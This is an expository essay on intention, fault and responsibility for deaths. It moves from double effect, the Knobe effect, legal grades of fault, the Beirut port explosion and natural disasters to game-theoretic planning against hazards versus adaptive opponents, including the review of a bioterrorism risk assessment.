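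Defenders of double effect also point out that critics still have to explain why terror bombing seems so much worse when the two raids have the same results. If the pilots make identical movements over the same target and everything goes as they expect, the raids differ only in intention. Scanlon would then have to say that both are permissible or neither is, which many people find hard to accept.

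Ezio Di Nucci argues that the example doesn't include enough information about the pilots. If both believe that killing the children would weaken the enemy, we need to know why only Terror Bomber sets out to do it, and his immoral choice may explain the difference without appealing to the doctrine. If only Terror Bomber believes this, Strategic Bomber might have done the same had he believed it too.

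The last possibility would reflect badly on Strategic Bomber, but it wouldn't change what he is aiming for on this raid. Someone who would steal if he were poor isn't stealing now. The possibility does matter for predicting his next mission, because a pilot who attacks the plant today may attack the school once he hears that terror works.

### What people call intentional

People outside philosophy seem to use moral judgements to decide what was intentional. In 2003, Joshua Knobe told people in a park a story about a company chairman. A vice-president tells the chairman that a new programme will raise profits but also harm the environment. The chairman answers that he doesn't care at all about the environment and only wants as much profit as possible. The programme goes ahead and harms the environment. Other participants heard the same story with "help" in place of "harm".

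Eighty-two percent of those who heard the harmful version said the chairman harmed the environment intentionally, but only 23% of those who heard the helpful version said he helped it intentionally. In both stories he wants profit, foresees a side effect and doesn't care about it.

Knobe repeated the experiment with a lieutenant who orders a squad to the top of a hill. In one version the order moves soldiers into the enemy's line of fire, and in the other it moves them out. The lieutenant says he cares only about taking the hill. When soldiers died, 77% of participants said he had caused this intentionally, but only 30% said the same when he saved them.

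Kennedy's *Knobe (2003) Replication* reports that Knobe asked a total of 120 people, across two experiments, how much praise or blame the character deserved. They gave a lot of blame for harm and very little praise for help.

The sample was small, but FORRT's *Intentional action and side effects in ordinary language* lists two successful replications from 2018. In the larger one, Many Labs 2, the two versions differed by 1.75 standard deviations, compared with 1.45 in the original.

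Rasouli Manesh's attempted replication, *Examining the replicability of the knobe effect*, did not find the effect among 416 Iranian university students. Each student read one of 16 stories, half of them about harm and half about help. Only 26 students read each story, and both the stories and the participants differed from Knobe's, so it is hard to tell which change explains the different result.

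Knobe and Philip Pettit later suggested an explanation. We expect people to be reluctant to cause harm, so someone indifferent to it seems closer to wanting it than he should be. We also expect people to be at least slightly keen to do good, so someone indifferent to doing good seems to want it less than he should.

Whatever the explanation, the word "intentionally" is a poor guide to optimisation. The chairman's company pursues profit in both stories. People who call a polluter's harm intentional may be blaming the polluter, perhaps fairly, but that doesn't show that the polluter was aiming at the harm.

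### Four grades of fault

Criminal lawyers need definitions that depend less on such impressions. The Model Penal Code, which the American Law Institute published in 1962 as a pattern for state laws, defines four grades of fault. The table applies them to deaths in a block of flats.

| Grade | The person's state of mind | Example | Offence |
|---|---|---|---|
| Purpose | Causing death is the person's conscious object | A bomber wants the residents dead | Murder |
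| Knowledge | The person is practically certain that death will follow | An owner blows up the building for the insurance while people are asleep inside | Murder |
| Recklessness | The person consciously disregards a substantial and unjustifiable risk | A landlord knows that the boiler leaks gas but puts off the repair to save money | Manslaughter, or murder if the conduct shows extreme indifference to human life |
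| Negligence | The person is unaware of such a risk but should have noticed it | A landlord never has the boiler checked and doesn't realise that it leaks | Negligent homicide |

For recklessness and negligence, the lapse must also be a gross departure from how a law-abiding or reasonable person would behave.

Only the bomber in the table is trying to cause the deaths. The owner who wants the insurance money would be just as happy if everyone were out, yet he commits the same offence. The Code also has a general defence for people who cause harm to avoid a greater one, which doesn't depend on whether the harm they cause is a means or a side effect.

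Purpose matters more when someone helps with another person's crime. A shopkeeper who sells chemicals to the bomber, knowing what they are for but not caring, generally isn't an accomplice under the Code unless he also has the purpose of promoting the crime.

Recklessness and negligence differ in whether the person is aware of the risk, not in whether he steers towards the harm. A reckless landlord and a negligent one both leave a leaking boiler in place, and the gas has the same effect in each case. But the reckless landlord had the information he needed to prevent the deaths and chose to ignore it.

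### Liability without fault

In civil cases, people sometimes have to pay for harm they caused without being at fault. Blasting is the standard example. In *Spano v. Perini Corp.* (1969), contractors building a tunnel in New York set off 194 sticks of dynamite, which wrecked a garage 125 feet away. The garage owner didn't try to prove they had been careless, and New York's highest court decided he didn't have to, because someone who chooses to blast in such a place should bear the cost of the damage.

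Lawyers call this strict liability. It usually applies to uncommon activities that remain very dangerous even when everyone takes reasonable care, but it doesn't cover every harm they cause. In *Foster v. Preston Mill Co.* (1954), blasting frightened the mother mink on a farm about two miles away, and they killed their young. The court refused to apply strict liability because the risk of upsetting mink isn't what makes blasting unusually dangerous.

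Strict liability can change what a company does. Suppose a careful blasting job would earn $100,000 but has a 1 in 100 chance of causing $20 million of damage, so the expected damage is $200,000. If the company has to pay only for damage caused by carelessness, it takes the job and the neighbours bear the risk. Under strict liability it has to pay for the damage however careful it was, so it expects to lose $100,000 and turns the job down.

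Optimisation becomes dangerous when a goal leaves out something people need, as discussed in the previous section. Strict liability adds part of the cost of the harm to a company's expenses, so a company seeking profit also tries to avoid the harm. This works less well when the company would go bankrupt before paying for the damage, or when nobody can trace the harm to its source.

### The Beirut port explosion

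The many people involved in the Beirut explosion of 4 August 2020 knew different amounts about the explosive material at the port, and apparently none of them wanted the deaths. Human Rights Watch's *They Killed Us from the Inside* (2021) traces how the material got there and who knew about it.

The ship *Rhosus* brought 2,750 tonnes of ammonium nitrate to Beirut in November 2013. Farmers use the chemical as a fertiliser, but it can explode under extreme heat and pressure in a confined space. In October 2014, workers moved it to hangar 12, where it stayed for nearly six years beside oil, kerosene, hydrochloric acid, five miles of fuse and 15 tons of fireworks. Homes and businesses surrounded the port.

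In April 2014, before the ship was unloaded, its captain's lawyers sent the port a warning with a 16-page list of earlier ammonium nitrate disasters. An official at the transport ministry acknowledged the dangers in his reply, but his letters to the state's legal representatives were mostly about the risk that the ship would sink. A judge then ordered the ministry to unload the cargo and store it somewhere appropriate.

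In 2020, Major Joseph Naddaf of the State Security agency reported that a fire could cause a huge explosion with catastrophic consequences for the port. The report his agency sent to President Michel Aoun and Prime Minister Hassan Diab on 20 July left out that sentence and focused on theft, although it did describe the material as highly explosive.

On 4 August, workers were repairing the hangar to keep thieves out. Sparks from their welding may have started the fire, but the cause remains unproven. Firefighters arrived without knowing about the ammonium nitrate, which exploded at 6:08 p.m. Human Rights Watch counted 218 deaths. Libnanews' *Port de Beyrouth* (2026) cites a later count of at least 236 dead and more than 7,000 injured, which two human rights organisations published in August 2025.

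The deaths were a byproduct, like those in the gas explosion, unless someone started the fire in order to kill. Nothing in the officials' conduct suggests that they were trying to cause deaths either. Their responsibility depends on what they knew, what they should have found out and what they had the power to do.

The answers differ from person to person. The head of General Security, another agency, said he knew only that the cargo was a hazardous substance for breaking rocks and making fertiliser, and that it was outside his authority. Diab said he asked for a report in June 2020 and then forgot about it. Someone who forgets a danger isn't consciously disregarding it, so his account would point towards negligence under the Model Penal Code. But Diab also received the July report, and gave Human Rights Watch conflicting accounts of whether he had read it.

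Human Rights Watch concluded that several authorities were at least criminally negligent, and that some officials appeared to have foreseen deaths and tacitly accepted the risk. Under Lebanese law, that could amount to "homicide with probable intent", which requires a person to foresee the crime and accept the risk that it will happen. This standard is less demanding than knowledge in the Model Penal Code, because the person needn't be practically certain of the result. It can also be hard to prove, because an official who thinks harm is unlikely and one who accepts the risk may both file the same letter and do nothing else.

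The first investigating judge, Fadi Sawan, charged Diab and three former ministers with negligence in December 2020. A court removed Sawan two months later. His successor, Tarek Bitar, sought to prosecute several senior figures for homicide with probable intent. The National's *Judge's Beirut port investigation complete after years of obstruction* (2026) reports that defendants claimed immunity, refused to appear and filed lawsuits to remove him. The chief public prosecutor, whom Bitar had charged, responded by charging Bitar, but the authorities later dropped the charges against Bitar.

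Bitar resumed work in early 2025 and closed his investigation on 30 March 2026. About 70 people faced charges, and none was in detention in Lebanon, according to Shafaq News' *Beirut Port blast investigator closes case, refers file to prosecutor*. A prosecutor, Mohammed Saab, then sent Bitar a non-binding 270-page opinion. Yeni Şafak's *Beirut port blast case nears indictment after six years* says the opinion reportedly holds Aoun criminally responsible. Aoun has filed a complaint about the reports.

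On 4 November, Bitar charged four retired army officers over their suspected knowledge of the ammonium nitrate (Naharnet, *Bitar charges army's ex-chief of staff and three retired officers*, 2026). Libnanews points out that knowing about a cargo is different from understanding its risks or having the power to remove it, and that the officers are still presumed innocent.

The head of Lebanon's Higher Judicial Council promised an indictment before the end of the year. Nobody had yet been punished, according to Naharnet's *Abboud stresses port blast indictment before year's end* (2026). On 4 December, MTV Lebanon's *تفجير المرفأ... بالأسماء* reported that Bitar would soon recall about 40 defendants and that delays in notifying them could push the indictment into early 2027. Its list of defendants includes ministers and generals, three workers from the repair team, and Naddaf, who had warned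 that the port might explode.

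## Deaths with no agent behind them

At Beirut port, investigators could look for people who had known about the danger and done nothing. When an earthquake destroys a remote village or a soil bacterium infects a small cut, there may be nobody to investigate. Earthquakes and bacteria have no state of mind, so none of the grades of fault applies to them. But they still kill people, and others might have been able to save those people.

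### Why resentment doesn't fit an earthquake

In "Freedom and Resentment" (1962), the philosopher P. F. Strawson points out that someone who treads on your hand by accident while trying to help you may hurt you just as much as someone who does it out of contempt, but you would normally resent only the person who showed contempt. Strawson calls resentment a reactive attitude. Mason (2013), in *Attitudes, Reactive*, describes reactive attitudes as responses to the good will, ill will or indifference that people show towards each other and themselves.

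Gratitude and feelings of betrayal are reactive attitudes too. *Freedom, Resentment, and the Metaphysics of Morals* contrasts them with frustration, relief and disappointment, which don't depend on what anyone intended. It also describes two variations, indignation at how one person has treated another and guilt about our own behaviour.

A farmer whose house collapses in an earthquake may feel grief, terror and frustration. If he resented the earthquake, he would be treating it as something that owed him consideration and failed to give it. The same is true of resenting bacteria, even where natural selection has favoured killing, as with anthrax. Anthrax bacteria have no more ill will than tetanus bacteria, which kill incidentally, so a death can be an optimised outcome without being something to resent.

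Strawson also asks when we should stop resenting people. Some excuses, such as "he was pushed", show that an injury didn't express ill will, but we could still resent the same person on another occasion. With a small child or someone with a severe mental illness, we may have to give up resentment more generally. According to the Open University's guide to the essay, Strawson thinks an "objective attitude" is appropriate in such cases, in which we think mainly about how to manage or treat the person.

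Strawson says that you can fight someone toward whom you take an objective attitude, although you can't quarrel with him. Doctors fight tetanus with vaccines and antitoxin without needing to resent the bacterium. How hard they should fight is a separate question, because reactive attitudes respond to the will of whoever caused the harm, while a duty to prevent it falls on whoever is able to. If a nurse has the antitoxin but goes home early instead of giving it, the patient's family can resent her, and she can feel guilty.

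In *Living High and Letting Die*, Peter Unger (1996) imagines a driver who finds a man at the roadside with a leg badly cut on barbed wire. The driver leaves him there because his blood would ruin the car's expensive seats, and the man loses the leg. Most people condemn the driver, although he didn't cause the injury. They are much more lenient towards someone who throws away a charity's appeal for $100, even though the money would have saved more than 30 children from dying of disease.

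Unger thinks this leniency is a mistake and that people in rich countries must give away a great deal. Many philosophers find that too demanding. Neither case involves an attacker, so they can disagree with Unger about how much we have to give without disagreeing about whether natural harm matters.

### The parity argument

A simple argument suggests that natural deaths matter as much as killings when we decide what to prevent:

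1. A death is just as bad for the person who dies, whatever causes it.
2. The strength of our reason to prevent a death depends on how bad the death is.
3. So we have equally strong reasons to prevent natural deaths and killings.

The comparison assumes that everything else is equal, including the victims' ages, how much they suffer and how much it would cost to save them. It concerns which deaths to prevent and doesn't imply that killing someone is no worse than failing to save someone, so it leaves open whether Foot's hospital may make the gas.

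One objection to the first premise is that murder can involve a special kind of suffering. A woman who realises that her husband has poisoned her suffers in a way she wouldn't if she had eaten a poisonous mushroom by mistake. But this suffering comes before her death, and she doesn't experience it if she never learns the cause. Some philosophers think that being wronged makes a person's life go worse even if they never find out. If they are right, the premise isn't strictly true, though the difference seems small beside the loss of 40 years of life.

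The wrong may also matter apart from its effect on the victim. Suppose a flood is sweeping one man away while an attacker is about to push another into the water, and a rescuer can save only one of them. If she stops the attacker, she prevents a murder as well as a death, and some people would think she should stop him for that reason.

Now suppose there are two people in the flood. If preventing the wrong of a murder were as important as preventing a death, the rescuer would have no reason to prefer saving the two. Most people would probably save the two, which suggests that they give the wrong less weight than a life. If it counted for a tenth as much, stopping ten murders would be as important as preventing eleven accidental drownings. The wrong would then break ties but rarely outweigh a difference in numbers.

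The attacker has already done something terribly wrong by the time the rescuer throws the rope. She can't undo that, but she can still save his victim's life, just as she can save the people in the flood.

### Fear, deterrence and the duty of the state

Murders also frighten people who are never attacked. After a stabbing, a whole street may stay indoors at night, while a neighbour's heart attack has no such effect. This is a good reason to read the second premise as covering how bad a death is for everyone, not only for the person who dies. It isn't a reason to put killings in a separate class, because epidemics and aftershocks also frighten people, and an undetected poisoning frightens no one.

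Another objection is that punishment can deter murderers but not earthquakes. Deterrence affects how many deaths a measure prevents, not how important each death is. Suppose that convicting one murderer deters two others, and that vaccinating one child stops two others from catching a fatal disease. Both measures do good beyond the original case, and under the parity argument, we can prefer whichever saves more lives.

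The state may have a special duty to protect people from violence, because it forbids them to take revenge and often restricts the weapons they can carry. This gives a government, unlike a passing stranger, an additional reason to prevent murders. However, people also need governments because they can't protect themselves from violence on their own, and the same is true of floods and epidemics.

European human rights law extends the duty to protect life to natural disasters. In *Budayeva and Others v. Russia* (2008), the European Court of Human Rights held that Russia had violated the right to life by failing to protect people in the town of Tyrnauz from deadly mudslides in 2000. The authorities had neither repaired the damaged defences nor set up a proper warning system. The court said governments should have more leeway with natural hazards than with dangerous human activities, because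 the weather is beyond human control. This leeway reflects what we can reasonably expect of a government, and it doesn't make the deaths less bad.

A death isn't much less important to prevent just because nobody is trying to bring it about, though a killing may involve a further wrong, cause more fear or fall under a stricter duty.

### Misfortune and injustice

In *The Faces of Injustice* (1990), the political theorist Judith Shklar argues that whether a disaster is a misfortune or an injustice often depends on whether other people were able and willing to act on the victims' behalf. The line is therefore not fixed, with earthquakes on one side and massacres on the other. The difference matters to victims, who can expect sympathy for a misfortune but can make demands over an injustice.

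Earthquakes are one of her examples. The tremor is natural, but buildings may collapse because contractors ignored the rules and bribed the inspectors, and people may die because the authorities made no plans to rescue them.

Shklar also describes "passive injustice", an idea she takes from the Roman writer Cicero. Citizens and officials are passively unjust when they could prevent a wrong or relieve suffering, and ought to, but do nothing. Suppose an unusually strong earthquake destroyed a town where every building met the safety code. If the rescue service then ignored the poorest district, the people trapped there would suffer an injustice, even though nobody caused the collapse.

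On this view, the same natural process can lead to a misfortune in one century and an injustice in another. Doctors in the fourteenth century couldn't cure plague, but antibiotics now can if patients get them early enough. A health ministry that had the drugs but left patients to die couldn't excuse itself by saying that the bacterium was natural.

"Could have acted" needs a limit, though. A government might be able to make every house withstand the strongest possible earthquake, but only by closing its hospitals to pay for it. The test should be what it could have done at a reasonable cost, and people will disagree about that. People can also blame someone for deaths that no one caused. During the Black Death, mobs accused Jews of poisoning wells and murdered them.

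Shklar thinks we should listen to the victims before deciding, since officials often have an interest in calling a disaster bad luck. *Earthquakes, attributions, and psychopathology* gives some idea of what victims think. People in a rural community rated how far various things had caused their earthquake damage and, separately, how much each was to blame. Both scales ran from 0 to 9. These are some of the average ratings:

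| | Cause | Blame |
|---|---|---|
| Nature | 7.5 | 5.5 |
| Building firms | 4.6 | 5.6 |
| The State | 3.8 | 4.9 |
| The municipality | 3.4 | 3.9 |
| Chance | 2.8 | 2.3 |
| God | 0.7 | 0.7 |

Building firms and the State scored higher for blame than for cause, as we would expect if people were judging what these bodies should have done. But nature's blame score was almost as high as the builders'. Some people may have used "blame" to mean little more than "cause", or they may have been angry with nature. Strawson's account fits either explanation, because people can feel resentment where it makes no sense.

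### Voltaire and Rousseau on Lisbon

On the morning of 1 November 1755, an earthquake struck Lisbon while many people were in church for All Saints' Day. A tsunami and fires followed, and tens of thousands of people died. People who believed that God controlled nature saw an agent behind the deaths, and some preachers said that he was punishing the city for its sins.

In his *Poem on the Lisbon Disaster*, Voltaire attacked the idea that the earthquake was divine punishment. He asked whether Lisbon had been more wicked than London or Paris, and what crime the infants crushed at their mothers' breasts had committed. He also rejected the more optimistic view that such events are part of the best possible world. The survivors could hardly take comfort in serving a greater good that nobody could identify.

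Jean-Jacques Rousseau replied in a letter in August 1756 that nature hadn't gathered 20,000 houses of six or seven storeys in one place. He argued that people would have suffered much less harm if they had lived further apart and in lighter buildings. He added that some had died because they stayed to save their clothes, papers or money.

Rousseau defended God against the charge of cruelty by attributing the deaths to how the victims had built their city. His explanation works just as well without God, but it can lead to blaming the victims. A servant who slept on the sixth floor hadn't designed the house and probably couldn't afford to live anywhere safer.

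By Shklar's standard, most of the deaths on that first morning look like misfortune. Lisbon had suffered a serious earthquake in 1531, so the danger wasn't completely unknown, but nobody could predict the next one or be sure how to build a tall house that would survive it. After 1755, the government had much of the city centre rebuilt with flexible timber frames inside the walls. A builder who later left out the frame to save money would have had a much weaker case for calling any resulting deaths misfortune.

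### How natural is a natural disaster?

In 1976, Phil O'Keefe, Ken Westgate and Ben Wisner made a modern version of Rousseau's point in *Taking the naturalness out of natural disasters*. Disasters had become more frequent, but the three saw no change in geology or climate large enough to explain the increase, so they concluded that people had become more vulnerable, largely because of poverty. Many researchers now avoid the term "natural disaster".

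Two earthquakes in 2010 show how much vulnerability can matter. The one in Haiti had a magnitude of 7.0 and the one in Chile a magnitude of 8.8. Each extra unit of magnitude means about 32 times as much energy, so the earthquake in Chile released about 500 times as much:

10^(1.5 × 1.8) ≈ 500

The earthquake in Chile killed about 500 people. Estimates for Haiti range from tens of thousands to more than 300,000. Part of the difference was natural, because the Haitian earthquake was shallow and close to the crowded capital. But Chile had also enforced strict building standards for decades, and Haiti hadn't.

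Some disasters are natural. If an asteroid large enough to kill everyone had struck in 1755, nobody could have deflected it, and better housing would have saved no one. Even when people contribute to a disaster, it doesn't follow that anyone was aiming for the deaths. A builder who leaves out steel to save money, like the cement company with its fumes, isn't trying to kill anyone and would prefer that no earthquake ever came.

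### How people weigh the cause of a harm

Under the parity argument, equal harms should get roughly equal weight, but people in experiments often weigh them differently. In a series of studies reported in *Intentional Harms Are Worse, Even When They're Not*, Ames and Fiske (2013) found that people saw intended harms as worse than unintended ones.

One study used a story about a chief executive whose bad investment cut his employees' pay. The Association for Psychological Science's *Intent to Harm* explains that he made a mistake in one version, and in the other lost the money on purpose so that employees would work harder for future profits. Scientific American's *A "Blame Bias" Distorts Our Judgment* reports that, of the 80 participants, those who read the second version rated the harm 39% higher. The pay cut was the same in both versions, but employees whose boss hurt them on purpose have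 more reason to worry about what he will do next, so participants might reasonably have expected them to suffer more.

A study of 55 people is harder to explain away. Each read about a town that was short of water, either because of a drought or because a man had deliberately diverted the river. They then saw a quick series of costs, such as $80 for lost medical supplies and $600 for lost crops, and estimated the total.

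| | Total | Difference from the true total |
|---|---|---|
| True total | $2,862 | not applicable |
| Average estimate, drought | $2,753 | 4% too low |
| Average estimate, deliberate diversion | $5,120 | 79% too high |

The overestimate persisted when participants could earn money for being accurate. It also persisted when they could enter a separate amount to punish the man, so they weren't just using the total to express disapproval.

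Scientific American says the comparison group's story involved an accidental diversion, while the Association for Psychological Science and *Making the Bad Seem Worse* (2013), a blog post about the research, say it involved a lack of rain. If it was a drought, the two stories differed in both whether a person caused the shortage and whether anyone intended it, and we can't tell from this study alone which difference made people overestimate.

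Ames and Fiske think that people who want to blame someone build a case by exaggerating the damage. In some of their studies, the same person caused harm either by accident or on purpose, and the desire to blame largely accounted for the difference in people's estimates of the damage. *Making the Bad Seem Worse* notes that they couldn't check this for the drought because there was nobody to blame. In a follow-up paper, *Perceived intent motivates people to magnify observed harms*, they adapted methods from animal research to measure the motivation to blame instead of inferring it from moral judgements.

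Harm can seem worse when people caused it, even if they meant no harm. Siegrist and Sütterlin (2014), in *Human and Nature‐Caused Hazards*, found in four experiments that people judged the same bad outcome more harshly if humans had caused it. In one pair of stories, quoted in Siegrist (2018), a large amount of oil leaks into the sea and kills more than 1,200 birds. The oil comes from an oil platform in one story and from natural cracks in the seabed in the other.

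Siegrist and Sütterlin also found that people given identical information about the risks of nuclear and solar power still judged nuclear power more negatively. Their explanation is that feelings about a hazard affect how people interpret new facts about it. *The lasting effect of the Romantic view of nature* suggests that people with an idealised view of nature may be especially forgiving of natural hazards and harsh about human ones.

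Legal training doesn't seem to remove the difference. In *The impact of legal expertise on moral decision-making biases*, judges, attorneys and a comparison group rated harmful actions from 1 to 9. All three groups rated intentional harms as more severe than accidental ones, although the researchers had matched the range of harms. The judges and attorneys agreed with the comparison group about intentional harms but rated accidental ones lower, so their gap was wider. However, some participants may have thought that a malicious action is more harmful in itself, an interpretation that would not be possible if they had been estimating a sum of money.

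*Perceived morality of direct versus indirect harm* replicated a 2002 experiment in which people judged an action less harshly if it caused harm as a byproduct than if it caused the harm directly. The preference appeared among 46 students in Hong Kong and 314 Americans online, at just under half a standard deviation in each group. This supports the idea that people care about how harm comes about, but the experiment measured how they judged the action, not how they judged the damage.

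Most experiments of this kind are about individuals. Yonas (2025) notes in *Prioritizing Intent in Judgments of Intergroup and Intragroup Harms* that researchers rarely consider how the same moral judgements work in groups. The results may therefore not apply to wars or to disasters that affect whole nations.

### Worse harm, but less help

People who think a harm is worse aren't always more willing to relieve it. The Association for Psychological Science's *Donate to Help?* describes experiments by Hanna Zagefka and colleagues in which some participants read about a natural disaster, such as a tsunami, and others read about one that people had caused, for example by building substandard dams. Participants gave more money to victims of the natural disasters. They tended to blame victims of the human-caused disasters more and to think they did less to help themselves, even though corrupt officials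 had built the dams.

*Linking Human Destruction of Nature to COVID-19 Increases Support for Wildlife Conservation* distinguishes two effects that may explain the mixed results. Outrage can make people willing to pay more to deal with an environmental problem that humans caused. But they may be willing to pay less if they think someone else, such as a polluting company, is responsible.

The explanation for a disaster can also divide people. Chapman and Lickel (2016), in *Climate Change and Disasters*, asked 211 participants to read an article about a famine that followed severe droughts. One version attributed the droughts to climate change, and the other described the same famine without mentioning climate change. Climate sceptics gave stronger justifications for not helping the victims when they read the version that attributed the droughts to climate change.

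### Error or value

People in the water study made a mistake, because the correct total of the costs didn't depend on what the man intended. Scientific American describes a similar result by other researchers. Participants read about a nurse who cut off the food supply of a patient in a persistent vegetative state, and they thought the patient was more mentally aware if the nurse had done it on purpose. We may not know how aware such a patient is, but the nurse's motive can't change it.

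The bird case has no correct score to compare people's answers with. Someone who gives the platform spill a worse rating may be thinking that the company should have prevented it, or that it might happen again. Either could be a good reason to judge the whole event more harshly, but it wouldn't show that the oil was worse for the birds, which is what the first premise of the parity argument is about.

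People may also be relying on the rule that deliberate harm hurts more. This is usually true, because the victim often also feels insulted and may fear another attack. The rule fails when the harm is the same whether or not it was deliberate, as in the water study. *Responsibility Amplifies Empathic Forecasts*, by Gonzalez, Jung and Critcher, found that people expected pleasant and unpleasant videos to cause stronger reactions if they chose the videos themselves than if a computer chose at random. The paper drew partly on evidence that people overextend patterns that are normally reliable.

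Even if deliberate wrongs deserve extra weight, people need to estimate the damage accurately first. Suppose a town thinks preventing sabotage is worth 20% more than preventing the same loss from a drought. A loss of $2,862 from sabotage would then be weighted at about $3,434. If the town instead adds 20% to the inflated estimate of $5,120, it gets $6,144. It has then counted the saboteur's intention twice, and would treat his attack as more than twice as important to prevent as an equally damaging drought.

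## Planning for hazards and planning for opponents

A town that has decided how much it cares about sabotage and drought still has to decide where to put its guards and reservoirs. Damage estimates aren't enough to settle this, because a threat may change once the defences are in place.

### What a defence does to the probability

Quantitative risk analysis, as Paté-Cornell (2025) describes it, calculates the probability and consequences of the ways something could fail. For a natural hazard, part of that calculation stays the same however people prepare. Suppose a damaging earthquake strikes a valley about once every 100 years. Strengthening the valley's school makes it less likely to collapse in an earthquake, but the chance of an earthquake is still about 1 in 100 a year. Engineers can therefore use the same rate to compare different designs, and strengthening the school doesn't put the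 hospital next door in more danger.

Now suppose a bomber is choosing between the school and the hospital. If the school hires guards, he may go to the hospital instead. The chance of an attack on the hospital depends on what the school does, so nobody can look it up before deciding on the defences. If no one has ever bombed the school, that may be because it has always had guards, so the governors can't use the record of past attacks to predict what would happen if they sent the guards home.

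Golany, Kaplan and colleagues (2009), in *Nature plays with dice*, call uncertainty about an earthquake probabilistic and uncertainty about a bomber strategic. They worked out how to divide a limited budget among several sites in each case. The best plan against chance concentrates the money on the sites where it does the most good, while the best plan against an opponent spreads it to reduce the damage at whichever site is most vulnerable.

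### Two sites and one unit of protection

Suppose a strike would do $100 million of damage at site A or $60 million at site B. A planner has one unit of protection, which can go to one site or be split, and each share cuts that site's loss in proportion. If A gets a share x and B gets the rest, the losses in millions are:

Loss if A is struck = 100(1 − x)

Loss if B is struck = 60x

If a hazard is equally likely to strike either site, the expected loss is half the sum of the two losses, or 50 − 20x. This is lowest when x is 1, so the planner should protect only A and accept an expected loss of 30. But an opponent who sees that A is safe will attack B and cause a loss of 60. Against an opponent, the planner does best by making the two losses equal, which happens when x is 0.625.

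| Share for A | Share for B | Loss if A is struck | Loss if B is struck | Expected loss from chance | Loss to an opponent |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 | 0 | 60 | 30 | 60 |
| 0.625 | 0.375 | 37.5 | 37.5 | 37.5 | 37.5 |
| 0.5 | 0.5 | 50 | 30 | 40 | 50 |
| 0 | 1 | 100 | 0 | 50 | 100 |

Treating chance as an opponent raises the expected loss by 7.5, from 30 to 37.5. Treating an opponent as chance raises the loss by 22.5, from 37.5 to 60. The planner who makes the second mistake also gets a misleading forecast, expecting a loss of 30 when the opponent will inflict 60.

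Even against an opponent, a planner with 0.4 units or less should give all of it to A rather than spread it, because an attack on A does at least as much damage as one on B until the loss at A falls to 60. With half a unit, A should get 0.4375 and B 0.0625, which leaves a loss of 56.25 at each. Dividing the half unit in proportion to what each site could lose would leave 68.75 at A. Golany and colleagues point out that neither of their best plans matches the common practice of dividing protection proportionally, though in this example the proportional split is right against an opponent when there is exactly one unit.

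The opponent may have to choose without seeing the defences. *Allocating multiple defensive resources in a zero-sum game setting* (Golany, Goldberg and Rothblum, 2012) analyses a game in which both sides decide at the same time. In the two-site example, the planner's best split is still 0.625 and 0.375. The opponent's best strategy is to strike A with probability 3/8 and B with probability 5/8. If he struck each site half the time, the planner could reduce the expected loss to 30 by protecting only A.

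So the opponent strikes the less valuable site more often. We have to calculate the probabilities because they depend on what each side could gain by changing its plan. We would be unlikely to guess this result from the value of the sites, and we couldn't have found it in a table of past attacks.

### An opponent who tries harder

An opponent can change how much effort he makes as well as where he directs it. In one example from Zhuang and Bier (2007), in *Balancing Terrorism and Natural Disasters*, the probability that an attack causes damage is:

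P = a/(10(a + d + c))

In the formula, a is the attacker's effort, d is spending on defence, and c is the security the target already has. Suppose c is 1, and a successful attack is worth 100 units of effort to the attacker. He chooses the level of effort that maximises his expected gain minus that effort. The last column of the table shows what a planner would predict by assuming that his effort never changed.

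| Spending on defence | Attacker's effort | Probability of damage | Prediction with constant effort |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 2.16 | 6.8% | 6.8% |
| 1.5 | 2.50 | 5.0% | 4.6% |
| 5 | 1.75 | 2.3% | 2.6% |
| 9 | 0 | 0% | 1.8% |

A small defence achieves less than the planner expected because the attacker works harder to compensate. A large one achieves more than expected because it makes attacking less worthwhile, and at 9 units the attacker gives up. Flood walls have neither effect, since a river doesn't make decisions in response to them.

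More targets make the defender's problem worse. In another of Zhuang and Bier's examples, a defender with one target spends 1 unit guarding it against terrorists and nothing protecting it from natural disasters. Once the defender acquires a second target that the attacker values far more, the best plan is to spend 0.5 units guarding the second target against terrorists and 0.4 protecting the first from natural disasters. Guarding the first against terrorists is now wasteful because the attacker has lost interest in it.

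Zhuang and Bier conclude that strengthening many individual sites is a poor way to stop terrorism, and that the US government may have overemphasised terrorism relative to natural disasters. So an opponent's ability to adapt isn't always a reason to spend more on stopping him. The conclusion doesn't apply to intelligence work or border security, which protect many sites at once. They intend their model to provide general insights rather than exact budgets.

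Some measures help against both kinds of threat. An ambulance crew, for example, can treat people injured by an earthquake or a bomb. *Defending against terrorism, natural disaster, and all hazards* (Hausken, Bier and Zhuang, 2009) includes such measures among the defender's choices and compares outcomes when the defender moves first, when the terrorist moves first, and when both move at the same time.

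The order matters because an opponent can react to an announcement. Zhuang and Bier show that a defender generally does at least as well by revealing its defences before the attacker chooses, provided the attacker has a single best response. The defender could reveal the same defences it would have kept secret, and may be able to choose others that deter the attacker. Announcing a flood wall has no effect on the river, though it may reassure residents.

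### The dispute over bioterrorism

In 2006 the US Department of Homeland Security (DHS) assessed the risk of a deliberate release for each of 28 biological agents. It used an event tree, a diagram that branches at each point where events could go more than one way. Experts estimated the probability of each branch, and the program multiplied the probabilities along each path. Engineers developed the method for equipment failures, but some branches in this tree were terrorists' choices.

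DHS asked the US National Research Council to review the method. In 2008 the council's committee accepted that random variables suit natural disasters, but said that representing terrorists' decisions only in that way was a fundamental problem. For a clever opponent, it wrote, the probability of each choice "should be an output of analysis, not an input". The assessment's probabilities were based on past events, even though terrorists look ahead for weaknesses. The committee also thought that nearly every assumption in the model would have to change after the first attack, so it made little sense to calculate the effect of several attacks in a row.

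It also found problems unrelated to opponents, including mathematical errors and more detail than the data could support. It recommended that nobody base decisions on the assessment until DHS had corrected it.

In the National Academies' *Improving the Department of Homeland Security's Biological Threat Risk Assessment*, a chapter of the same report, the committee suggests several replacements. One keeps the tree but has the terrorist choose whichever branch leads to the greatest expected damage. Another has three stages:

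1. The government invests in defences that a terrorist can see.
2. The terrorist chooses the attack that will do the most damage in spite of them.
3. The government limits the damage with whatever it has already bought.

For example, the government can hand out an anthrax vaccine in the third stage only if it bought doses in the first. The committee also recommends red teaming, in which people play the terrorists and try to win. This can expose weaknesses that planners have missed, but it doesn't show which defence is the best value for money.

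The models in the chapter mostly assume that terrorists want to maximise the harm that the government wants to minimise. The committee notes that if terrorists want something else, the government does better than the model predicts. In the two-site example, the split of 0.625 and 0.375 holds the loss to 37.5 whatever the opponent prefers. But finding out what the opponent wants could reduce the loss further. If the planner knew that the opponent cared only about B, giving B the whole unit would reduce the loss to zero.

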